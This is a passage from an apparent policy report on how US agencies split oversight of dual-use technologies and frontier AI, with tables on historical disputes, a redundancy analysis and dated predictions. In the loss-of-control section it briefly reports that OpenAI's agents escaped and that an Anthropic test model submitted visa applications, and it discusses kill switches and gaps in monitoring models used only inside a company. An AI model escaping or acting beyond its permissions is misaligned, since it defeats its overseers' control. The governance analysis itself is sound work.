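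| Dangerous pathogen research | NIH and other funders | NIH and its grantees | The funder | Research without federal money | Not settled, despite a new policy in 2026 | 15 years so far |
| Testing of frontier models | CAISI, by voluntary agreement | CAISI, and the NSA for hacking | Nobody, by law | Companies that decline | Not settled, despite the June order | Open since May 2026 |
| Export order on Fable and Mythos | Commerce | Anthropic, Amazon and CAISI | Commerce | Similar foreign models | A new safeguard | 18 days (June 2026) |

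### Do security agencies want a veto or the whole job?

A veto suits a security agency well because another agency deals with the exporters. Defense can stop a sale it worries about while Commerce answers the exporter's complaints. The NSA had something close to a veto over civilian encryption standards after 1989, and it shaped encryption exports while State signed the licences. Defense and State have each had a veto over satellite licences since 1992.

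Three cases show the opposite pattern. The armed services wanted to hold the bombs themselves and were not satisfied with a right to object to how the AEC kept them. In 1984 the NSA obtained authority over security standards for nearly all government computers. In May 2026 the national cyber director proposed a large testing centre for AI models under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials replied that the proposal would drive companies away from voluntary cooperation, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

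That makes three cases for the pattern and three against, so a simple count doesn't support it. But in the exceptions, the security agencies already did similar work. Soldiers would have to use the bombs, and the NSA already protected secret computers and broke into foreign ones. Wilson's view that agencies fight hardest for tasks close to their main work would predict this. Processing applications from camera exporters has little to do with espionage, and no intelligence agency seems to have asked for that job.

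Some agencies may also seek full authority and settle for a veto or a share of the work. The NSA lost its authority over civilian computers in 1987 but had an effective veto two years later. The June 2026 order did not create the intelligence director's testing centre, but it made the NSA one of the three agencies that design the secret hacking tests and determine the threshold for covered models. Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) adds that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

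The bid for the whole job may not be over, either. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, was already coordinating AI policy when the White House chose him in November to run the national cyber director's office as well, until the Senate confirms a permanent director (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). He would then head both the office that proposed the testing centre and the agency meant to house it. His AI role also includes leading discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), which is far from intelligence work. But the president gave him that role, and there is no report that the intelligence agencies asked for it.

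### Civilian leads without their own experts

The AEC and NBS both had legal authority but lost much of it in practice to agencies with more staff. Soldiers did most of the work on the AEC's bombs, and NBS, after it became NIST, approved the NSA's suspect random number generator.

Satellite imagery is the best counterexample, because Commerce gained influence in 2020 even though NOAA never knew as much as Defense about what a radar image could reveal. The new tiers depended on what foreign companies were selling, which a Commerce official can find out without a security clearance. NIST also kept control of the Advanced Encryption Standard by getting cryptographers around the world to attack the candidates in public. A civilian agency can therefore manage without the security agency's experts if it can find other experts, or if the law sets a test that its own staff can apply.

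CAISI had the opposite problem from NBS. It had testers and agreements with companies, but no statute named it. The June order left it out, but CAISI seems to have kept the work. CyberScoop reported in July that the White House had made the centre's work one of its main ways of sorting frontier models, and Transformer reported that it was expected to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards. Both accounts are hard to check while the testing framework is secret. If they are right, the work stayed with the people who could do it, even though CAISI had no legal claim to it.

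### Borrowed powers

In two of the eleven cases, officials used export control to make up for domestic authority they lacked. They had no power in the 1990s to limit the encryption Americans used, or in June 2026 to withdraw an AI model. The Dutch government did something similar when it required an export licence for Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper.

The other cases do not fit this pattern. Congress had given agencies domestic powers over nuclear material and imaging satellites, so they needed no substitute. The controls on communications satellites really were aimed at exports to China. In biology, officials used research grants to influence laboratories they could not regulate directly. The Pentagon bought up satellite pictures of Afghanistan in 2001, and in 2026 the government asked companies to withhold pictures of the Gulf.

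A broader version of the pattern fits the cases better. Officials who lack authority over an activity use whatever related powers they have, and export control is convenient when companies sell their product abroad. These powers are often a poor match for the danger. The letter to Anthropic was about foreign users, but Americans lost access too, and grant conditions don't apply to a company that takes no grants.

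Borrowed powers can also leave the official who signs an order with less influence over it than others have. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon brought its concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although he did not oversee AI testing. Transformer reports that he and the White House chief of staff then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

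### Where gaps open

Many of the gaps involve activities that no agency funds, buys or licenses, such as privately funded work on unlisted pathogens, DNA orders from companies without federal grants, and an AI company's own pre-release tests.

However, this pattern is nearly true by definition. Funding, purchasing and licensing are most of the ways an agency gets a say over an activity, so an activity that involves none of them will usually be a gap in oversight.

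The cases that don't fit the pattern are more informative. With the uranium at Apollo, sales of radioactive material, and StarLink corn, an agency had authority but either did not use it or could not enforce its conditions. These gaps were harder to notice because an agency seemed to be in charge.

### What ends a dispute

Eight of the eleven disputes have ended. Foreign competition, scandal or Congress did most to end four of them: those over encryption standards, encryption exports, satellite imagery and communications satellites. Tarapur is a fifth if the Senate's vote counts, though that vote only let the president's decision stand. The dispute over the export order on Fable and Mythos came closest to ending by agreement. Anthropic built a better safeguard and Commerce withdrew its letter, but Commerce could have kept Anthropic's product off the market.

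This is the best supported of the five patterns, but it leaves out presidents. They moved the nuclear stockpile to the military, approved the fuel shipment to Tarapur and gave Commerce control of encryption exports. A change of president also helped the FDA keep its authority over genetically engineered farm animals. Presidents can act faster than Congress, but their successors can undo what they did. A statute lasts longer, although the NSA and NIST took less than two years to weaken the Computer Security Act with a memorandum.

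### What a second reviewer adds

Most of these disputes left two or more agencies with a say over the same thing. The standard defence of this arrangement comes from the political scientist Martin Landau. His *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) describes a pilot who landed safely after a rudder problem by using other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that duplication can make a whole system more reliable than its parts. He writes that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability" (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, 2022). For example, if inspectors work independently and each misses a tenth of the faults, two together miss a hundredth and three miss a thousandth.

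*The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) later extended the argument to management in general. It gives the example of Chrysler, which had eliminated its stock of spare parts to save money. A strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. Landau and Chisholm recommend first looking for the failures that could destroy a whole programme, and adding backups only against those.

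A reviewer can also fail by stopping something harmless. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error and applied it to NASA, which could launch an unsafe shuttle or ground a safe one. The rule for combining two reviewers' answers matters because a rule that reduces one kind of error increases the other.

Suppose 100,000 export applications arrive in a year and 1,000 of them are dangerous. Each reviewer misses 10% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, and the reviewers make their mistakes independently.

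Suppose two reviewers each misjudge 10% of dangerous sales and 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If either can block a sale, a dangerous one goes through only when both miss the danger, which happens 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). A safe sale goes through only when both approve it, which happens 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they block the other 19%. If both must agree to block a sale, 19% of dangerous sales go through and 1% of safe ones are blocked.

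| Rule | Dangerous sales that go through | Safe sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 100 (10%) | 9,900 (10%) |
| Two reviewers, either can block | 10 (1%) | 18,810 (19%) |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to block | 190 (19%) | 990 (1%) |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 28 (2.8%) | 2,772 (2.8%) |

Giving a second reviewer a veto therefore blocks 90 more dangerous sales and 8,910 more safe ones, or 99 safe sales for each additional dangerous one. That is probably worthwhile for smallpox but not for thermal cameras. It also depends on how many applications are dangerous. If a tenth were, the veto would block nine safe sales for each additional dangerous one.

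A majority vote among three reviewers produces fewer missed dangers and fewer false alarms than a single reviewer would. Export licence appeals use majority votes, which is a point in their favour. But the benefit assumes that every reviewer is looking for the same danger. If only a biologist can see that a model would help someone grow a virus, two colleagues who specialise in hacking will outvote her. When agencies look for different dangers, each needs a way to block proposals on its own subject, even though this causes more false alarms.

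### Shared blind spots and shared work

The 1% figure also depends on the reviewers making mistakes independently. Suppose each still misses ten dangerous items in every hundred, but both miss the same five, perhaps because both agencies read the same intelligence report. Those five always get through. Each reviewer also misses five of the other 95, but these misses rarely overlap. Just over 5% of the dangerous items therefore get past both reviewers, about five times as many as before. If their false alarms are still independent, they still stop 19% of the safe items.

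Reviewers may also take less care when they know somebody else will check. If each starts to miss 32% of the dangerous items, the two together miss slightly more than 10%, which is worse than one careful reviewer alone. They may stop fewer safe items, though, since careless reviewers tend to approve more items.

In the 1989 memorandum on encryption standards, NIST agreed to rely on the NSA's ratings of secure computer systems, so the two agencies provided only one review. The Apollo case was worse, because for years neither the AEC nor the FBI investigated a possible theft.

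This is the problem Gersen describes in Michael Ting's model, where agencies that share Congress's aims leave the work to one another. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) finds that duplication helps less if even one agency's aims are close to those of Congress. Congress may also not need a second agency if it can take the job away from the first, as it did with the AEC in 1974, though only after almost thirty years.

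Extra reviewers can even create new dangers. Sagan (2004) makes this argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* about proposals, made after the September 2001 attacks, to post more guards at nuclear sites. A spare aircraft engine helps if another one stops, but it could also catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, each new guard might help the thieves. Sagan adds that guards may leave the work to one another, and that people who feel safer may take more risks.

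The same reasoning applies to agencies that hold dangerous information. If each of five agencies has a 2% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance that at least one of them leaks it that year is nearly 10%.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan cites one critic who thought Sagan had overstated the problem and another who doubted that guards really back each other up. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that guards affect one another's performance, and thought the same issues arise whenever someone decides how many people to assign to a safety task.

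Ghaffarzadegan then built a computer simulation in which managers respond to any shortfall in security by hiring more guards. Security rose at first, then fell before it reached the target, because the managers had no extra capacity to supervise the new guards and some of those guards were working for the other side. The decline was worse when guards relied on one another. Overconfidence did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the site more exposed to insiders. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but it can't show how often any of this happens at a real site.

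### Tests on real agencies

Researchers have tested the effects of overlap between real agencies, though mostly in finance. Congress created its own budget office in 1975 partly to check the White House's forecasts. Krause and Douglas (2006), in *Does agency competition improve the quality of policy analysis?*, found that the White House's forecasts often got worse afterwards, though the economy may have become harder to predict. They also found that the two offices produced work of similar quality and shared information. The sharing is what one would expect if the offices also had the same blind spots.

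Banking offers a cleaner test, because state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so the banks cannot choose the more lenient supervisor. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks failed more often in states with lenient supervisors, which suggests that some of the federal downgrades were warranted. This supports Landau's point that a second reviewer catches things the first one missed. Agarwal and colleagues put more weight on the harm, arguing that inconsistent supervision delayed corrective action and raised banks' operating costs.

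The banking failures of 2008 have produced a similar disagreement. SIEPR's *Fixing fracture reforming fragmented US banking regulation* cites a congressional investigation that found poor coordination between two regulators worsened the collapse of Washington Mutual, a large savings bank. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* argues that Congress misdiagnosed another problem, banks shopping for the weakest regulator. Banks could do this because each regulator had exclusive authority over its own banks, so more overlap might have helped. Both could be right, since two regulators who coordinate badly may still be better than one a bank has chosen for its leniency.

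The harms of overlap are easier to measure than the benefits. *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) used the text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of its rules, to identify subjects that several agencies oversee. Affected companies had higher costs, lower productivity and slower growth, and small firms were more likely to leave the industry. Inconsistent requirements did more harm than duplicated ones. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, also found that overlapping agencies raised compliance costs for contractors on public projects in China.

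Neither study counts the dangerous products that a second agency stopped, and none of this research concerns weapons or pathogens. Still, the research suggests that overlap does the most harm when agencies make conflicting demands. For a camera exporter, getting contradictory answers from Commerce and State is a much bigger problem than sending them both the same form, which is tolerable.

### How far eleven cases can go

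The eleven disputes are a small sample, and they are not fully independent. The NSA and NIST appear in several of them, often under the same laws, and officials remembered the earlier fights. Foreign competition, scandal or Congress ended at most five of the eight finished disputes. Even if the count is five, a fair coin would give at least that many heads in eight tosses about 36% of the time.

All eleven disputes are American, and much of what happened in them depended on features of American government, such as Congress's power to overrule the president's departments and industry's ability to sue. Britain's AI Security Institute works under a different system, and these cases don't show whether British departments would fight in the same way.

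This report also includes these cases because agencies fought over them, so they make conflict look more common than it is. The former chair estimated that only about 1% of export applications reach the committee that settles disagreements. The CDC and USDA have shared control of anthrax for years with little trouble, but few histories cover such arrangements. Agencies probably settle most of their disputes by agreement before anyone outside hears of them.

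Secrecy may also make vetoes seem rarer than they are, because if the NSA persuaded NIST to drop a project before NIST announced it, there may be no public trace. The 2026 record is difficult to assess because much of it comes from unnamed officials with an interest in the outcome.

Finally, the outcomes were known before anyone tested the patterns. It is easy to see in hindsight that NBS was too weak to resist the NSA, but in 2019 NOAA also looked too weak to resist Defense. Classifying the cases also takes judgement, as with the Senate's vote on Tarapur. A fairer test would start with a list of dual-use technologies, including some missing here, such as machine tools and lasers, and predict which agency would prevail in each case before looking up the outcome.

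## How authority over dangerous AI is likely to be divided

The disputes over AI are unresolved, so it is still possible to predict their outcomes. Six risks matter here. A model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, build a biological weapon, build a nuclear or radiological weapon, or commit ordinary crimes. Someone could steal the model or send it abroad. A company could also lose control of it.

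Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a July 2026 analysis of planned AI talks between the United States and China, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. Power often lies with officials who know little about testing models rather than with those who know most. The table shows how this looked for each risk in early December 2026. CAISSI, called CAISI until the autumn, is the Commerce Department's testing centre.

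| Risk | Who has the expertise | Who has legal power | Likely contest | What may be left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | NSA, CAISSI | NSA's director over the review threshold, Commerce over exports | NSA, Commerce and the national cyber director | Companies that decline review |
| Biological weapons | CAISSI on models, CDC and USDA on pathogens | CDC and USDA, over listed pathogens | Commerce and HHS, mildly | Unlisted pathogens in private laboratories |
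| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy | Energy over secrets, NRC over civilian materials | Little | Radioactive material bought with forged papers |
| Criminal misuse | FBI | Justice, over the criminals | FBI and the companies | Open-weight models that criminals run themselves |
| Theft or export of weights | The companies and the intelligence agencies | Commerce over exports, FBI over theft | Commerce, Defense and State | Poor security before a theft |
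| Loss of control | The companies, then CAISSI | Nobody specifically | Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security | Models used only inside a company |

### Cyberattack and stolen models

Security agencies have fought hardest for work close to what they already do, so they will probably fight hardest for authority over AI's hacking capabilities. The NSA is likely to keep the secret tests and the threshold, while CAISI continues to deal with the companies and run most other tests. CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, will probably matter less than the June order suggests. It had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials by June, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

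The order does not specify what happens if the 30-day review ends while the testers and the company still disagree. The company can legally release the model, but it knows what happened to Anthropic. Because there is no set appeals process, a serious disagreement will probably go to whichever White House official can reach the president. Outsiders may not hear about it, since the White House announced on 3 August that the testing framework was finished but did not release it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

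The older cases are a better guide to exports of a model's weights, where Commerce has a stronger legal position than it had over Anthropic's ordinary customers. Defense, State and Energy can object to these exports through the usual licensing procedure.

That procedure does nothing to prevent theft. The AEC could find a shortfall when it took an inventory of the uranium at Apollo, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The FBI can investigate only if somebody notices. No agency clearly has the power to inspect a company's security beforehand, unless the company has agreed to it by contract.

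### Weapons and crime

Nuclear weapons are the easiest case to predict. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a Top Secret environment. They also worked with Anthropic on classifiers that detect dangerous nuclear questions, and are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Asia Society found that no other part of the government had run classified tests of frontier models as an ongoing practice.

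The Department of Energy has the nuclear weapons designers and, as successor to the Atomic Energy Commission, legal control over nuclear secrets. No other agency has much reason to want to oversee nuclear risks from AI. But companies take part in this oversight voluntarily, and it is unclear how secrecy law applies to a model that works out part of a bomb design from public facts.

Energy's tests may also miss the easiest route to a dirty bomb. The GAO investigators who bought radioactive material needed only an altered licence and a plausible company, not secret knowledge. A model could help with the licence and the company even if it performed poorly on physics. The NRC is responsible for closing that route, whatever Energy finds.

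No security agency seems to have sought control of the biological tests, so CAISSI will probably keep them by default. But each agency controls only part of the problem, so a dangerous project could go ahead even if every official followed the rules. Suppose a model helps a scientist at a privately funded company design a dangerous new virus. CAISSI may have found that the model could do this, but it had no power to delay the model's release. The virus is not on the select agent list, so the company does not have to tell the CDC. The DNA supplier has only private customers and does not screen their orders.

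With ordinary crime, the most likely conflict is between the FBI and AI companies. Agents will want records of what suspects asked a model, much as they wanted access to the content of telephone calls in the 1990s. If the companies resist, the NSA may again care less than the FBI about getting access, because its targets are abroad, though this prediction rests on one precedent. If a criminal runs an open-weight model at home, no company will have records to hand over.

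### Loss of control and models used only inside a company

In June 2026, loss of control looked like a clear gap in agency authority. After OpenAI's agents escaped in July, two House members proposed a bill requiring companies to install a "kill switch". According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would let Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies. A Senate bill would have the Energy Department test for loss of control.

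The White House task force also responded, asking the president's science advisers to study "model control and accountability", along with cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Ashley Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael of the Pentagon is to build a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents.

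Several departments may therefore have a claim to this risk, so overlap on paper is more likely than a complete gap. In practice, the risk could still go uncovered. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. An agency that took on the job could not easily show that it was doing it well but would be blamed for a disaster, and agencies tend to avoid such tasks.

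Models used only inside a company are a more likely gap. If a company trained a model to write its own software and run its experiments, and never planned to release it, the 30-day review in the June order would never begin. Commerce might act if foreign employees handled the weights, but foreign access has little to do with whether the model could escape. Michael's system will depend on the company noticing a problem and reporting it.

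Officials react when an internal model affects the outside world, but they have no routine way to examine one before then. Stan reports that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

A California law, SB 53, partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to summarize for the state any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The companies still do the assessing, and a federal law that overrode SB 53 without replacing this requirement would widen the gap.

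### Where AI differs from the older cases

One model can create every risk in the table, and the company usually makes a single decision to release it. That weakens the prediction that agencies will divide the work neatly by subject. Suppose six agencies could each block a release, and each wrongly objected to 10% of safe models. If their mistakes were independent, at least one agency would object to 47% of safe models. The White House would have a strong reason to let one office collect the objections and decide.

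In earlier conflicts over dual-use technology, authority tended to move to the agency with the most skilled staff. That pattern is a weaker predictor for AI, because the best experts now work for AI companies and every agency depends on those companies for access and methods. A company that can choose which agency to work with can strengthen that agency against another. The pattern still holds fairly well for hacking, where the NSA knows things the companies don't.

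The agencies that oversee AI are also customers for it. The Defense Department bought satellite pictures while restricting their sale, but now nearly every department wants the latest models. A long review delays access for a department's own staff, so security officials may push less hard for limits than they did over encryption.

Speed may be the biggest difference. At the early-2026 rate of six models in three months, an eight-year dispute like the one over encryption exports would span about 190 releases. Officials are unlikely to wait for a statute, so presidential orders, private letters and phone calls will probably settle more disputes than before. Foreign competition may also undermine restrictions faster. With Chinese models only months behind in hacking, a ban could become pointless before an agency finished writing an ordinary regulation.

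### Five proposals for settling the question

| Proposal | Who would lead | Could the government stop a release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser's review agency | A new agency | Yes, in an emergency | An essay from July |
| Great American AI Act | Commerce | Not over an auditor's findings | A draft; part of it is now a House bill |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISSI | No | A company's proposal from June |
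| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy | Yes, if the developer refuses to take part | In the Senate, not passed |
| Sanders-Casar bill | A Department of Artificial Intelligence | Yes | Introduced in September, not passed |

The plans differ in what happens when the government is slow. Khan explains that OpenAI would require CAISSI to evaluate a model before release, but would let the company release it anyway if the evaluation missed its deadline. A small, overworked centre would have little effect under that rule. The Sanders-Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until a new department had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Delay would therefore help the companies under OpenAI's plan and anyone who wanted a longer pause under the bill.

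*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an independent agency in response to the June export order. Rasser notes that the order followed Amazon's complaint to the Treasury Secretary within about a day. The agency would check such claims and choose a proportionate remedy. This would settle who hears the complaint, but unless Congress also limited Commerce's export powers and the NSA's role, the new agency would be one more body competing for the same authority.

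Rasser expects critics to say that industry would capture the agency. He replies that the present system already lets one company's unchecked claim decide what happens to another's product. That is a good criticism of what happened in June, but it doesn't show that a new agency would be harder to influence. Whether it was would depend on its funding, appointments and rules.

The draft Great American AI Act would settle the matter in Commerce's favour. According to Transformer, it would move the testing centre out of NIST but keep it in the department, and would require developers to hire licensed auditors but not to follow their advice. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft, introduced a narrower version, the Frontier Act, which includes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Trahan wants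 AI safety handled "out in the open" instead of "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Roll Call 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*).

The fate of the Computer Security Act suggests that a law giving Commerce authority would also need to give it enough staff and specify what happens when the NSA disagrees.

The Frontier Act would also override state laws on AI development for three years, and OpenAI wants federal law to replace the states' rules. Either plan could reduce conflict between the state and federal governments, but Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before CAISSI has working tests, the country could lose laws such as SB 53 and have nothing effective in their place.

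The case for having the Energy Department test AI is stronger than it may seem, because the department has secure laboratories and experience with nuclear tests, and promoting American business is not its main job. But it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would face a milder form of the AEC's conflict between promoting a technology and regulating it. It would also compete with CAISI unless Congress merged their work. Senator Josh Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

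The Sanders-Casar bill would come closest to creating a single decision-maker. Companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. The bill would probably meet the most resistance because it would take important work from several departments. The Homeland Security merger suggests that some disputes would continue even if the bill passed.

### Congress has its own turf conflicts

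Committees have reason to favour proposals that keep power with agencies they oversee. The House Science Committee, which handles NIST's legislation, considered the bill to put the testing centre into law. Zoe Lofgren announced her bid to chair the committee on 4 November, the day after the elections (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*, 2026). On 1 December the committee listed a hearing on AI's benefits (*Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026).

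The House Energy and Commerce Committee says its jurisdiction is the "broadest" of any authorising committee in Congress. It held a hearing on AI and biological risks in December 2025 (*O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, 2025). Its chairman, Brett Guthrie, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The committees that oversee the armed forces and intelligence agencies would want a say in any law that changed the NSA's role.

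Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Representative Ted Lieu had privately suggested a special bipartisan committee on AI if Democrats won the House. The committee could hold hearings on all these subjects. But such committees often can't send bills to the floor, so the older committees would probably keep most of their power.

Democrats won both chambers. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) estimated the day after the vote that they might have up to 56 senators and 261 representatives. They would still need Republican help to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require. If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take 11 senators and 29 representatives beyond those totals. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. A modest law that gives a role to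 agencies overseen by several different committees therefore looks more likely than one that creates a single powerful regulator.

### Britain and China

Britain has a similar mismatch between expertise and power, but less visible conflict. Its AI Security Institute tests models but has no regulatory powers. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025, and that the institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

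These links may help the institute avoid the quarrels that CAISI has had with the security agencies. The institute also has more money and staff than CAISI. Or British officials may have less to fight over, because most frontier models come from American companies and the institute can't stop their release. There may also have been private disagreements that haven't leaked.

China has the reverse of CAISSI's problem. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, runs the registration system for public generative AI services and requires security assessments of large language models. This gives it legal control over public release that American agencies lack. But Asia Society finds no Chinese agency with clear authority to assess frontier risks such as loss of control. Other ministries handle industry, economic planning, policing and intelligence. China's nearest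 counterpart to CAISSI is a network of institutions. Some of its members test models, but the network itself does not.

Authority is also divided in China, and Asia Society thinks this is partly deliberate, because Xi Jinping has balanced responsibilities among senior leaders. More of the American conflict seems to happen in public, through courts, congressional committees and leaks, which makes it easier to study and may make it look worse by comparison.

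### Predictions that dates can test

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, and Gold counts its 120 days from that date. That makes the deadline 12 February 2027, eleven days later than if the count had started with the president's announcement. The percentages below are judgements, because eleven past disputes are too few to calculate them from.

| By | Prediction | Probability | What would prove it wrong |
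|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2027 | Any public recommendations from the task force divide oversight among existing agencies | 80% | It recommends one agency for every major risk |
| 2 June 2027 | The government has published no procedure for settling disagreements between the NSA and Commerce over a model | 85% | It publishes the steps and says who decides |
| 31 December 2027 | The Energy Department still runs classified nuclear tests of AI models | 95% | The tests stop or another department takes them over |
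| 31 December 2027 | No federal agency has a standing power to inspect a model used only inside a company without its consent | 85% | A law or binding rule creates that power |
| 31 December 2027 | If Congress has passed a law on frontier testing, Commerce leads the work | 65% | The law names Energy, a security agency or a new body |
| 3 January 2029 | Congress has not created a Department of Artificial Intelligence | 95% | The department exists in law |

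The prediction about internal models is the one that events could most easily overturn. If a company's unreleased model caused serious damage, Congress might act within weeks, and it would probably choose whichever agency already had staff inside the companies.
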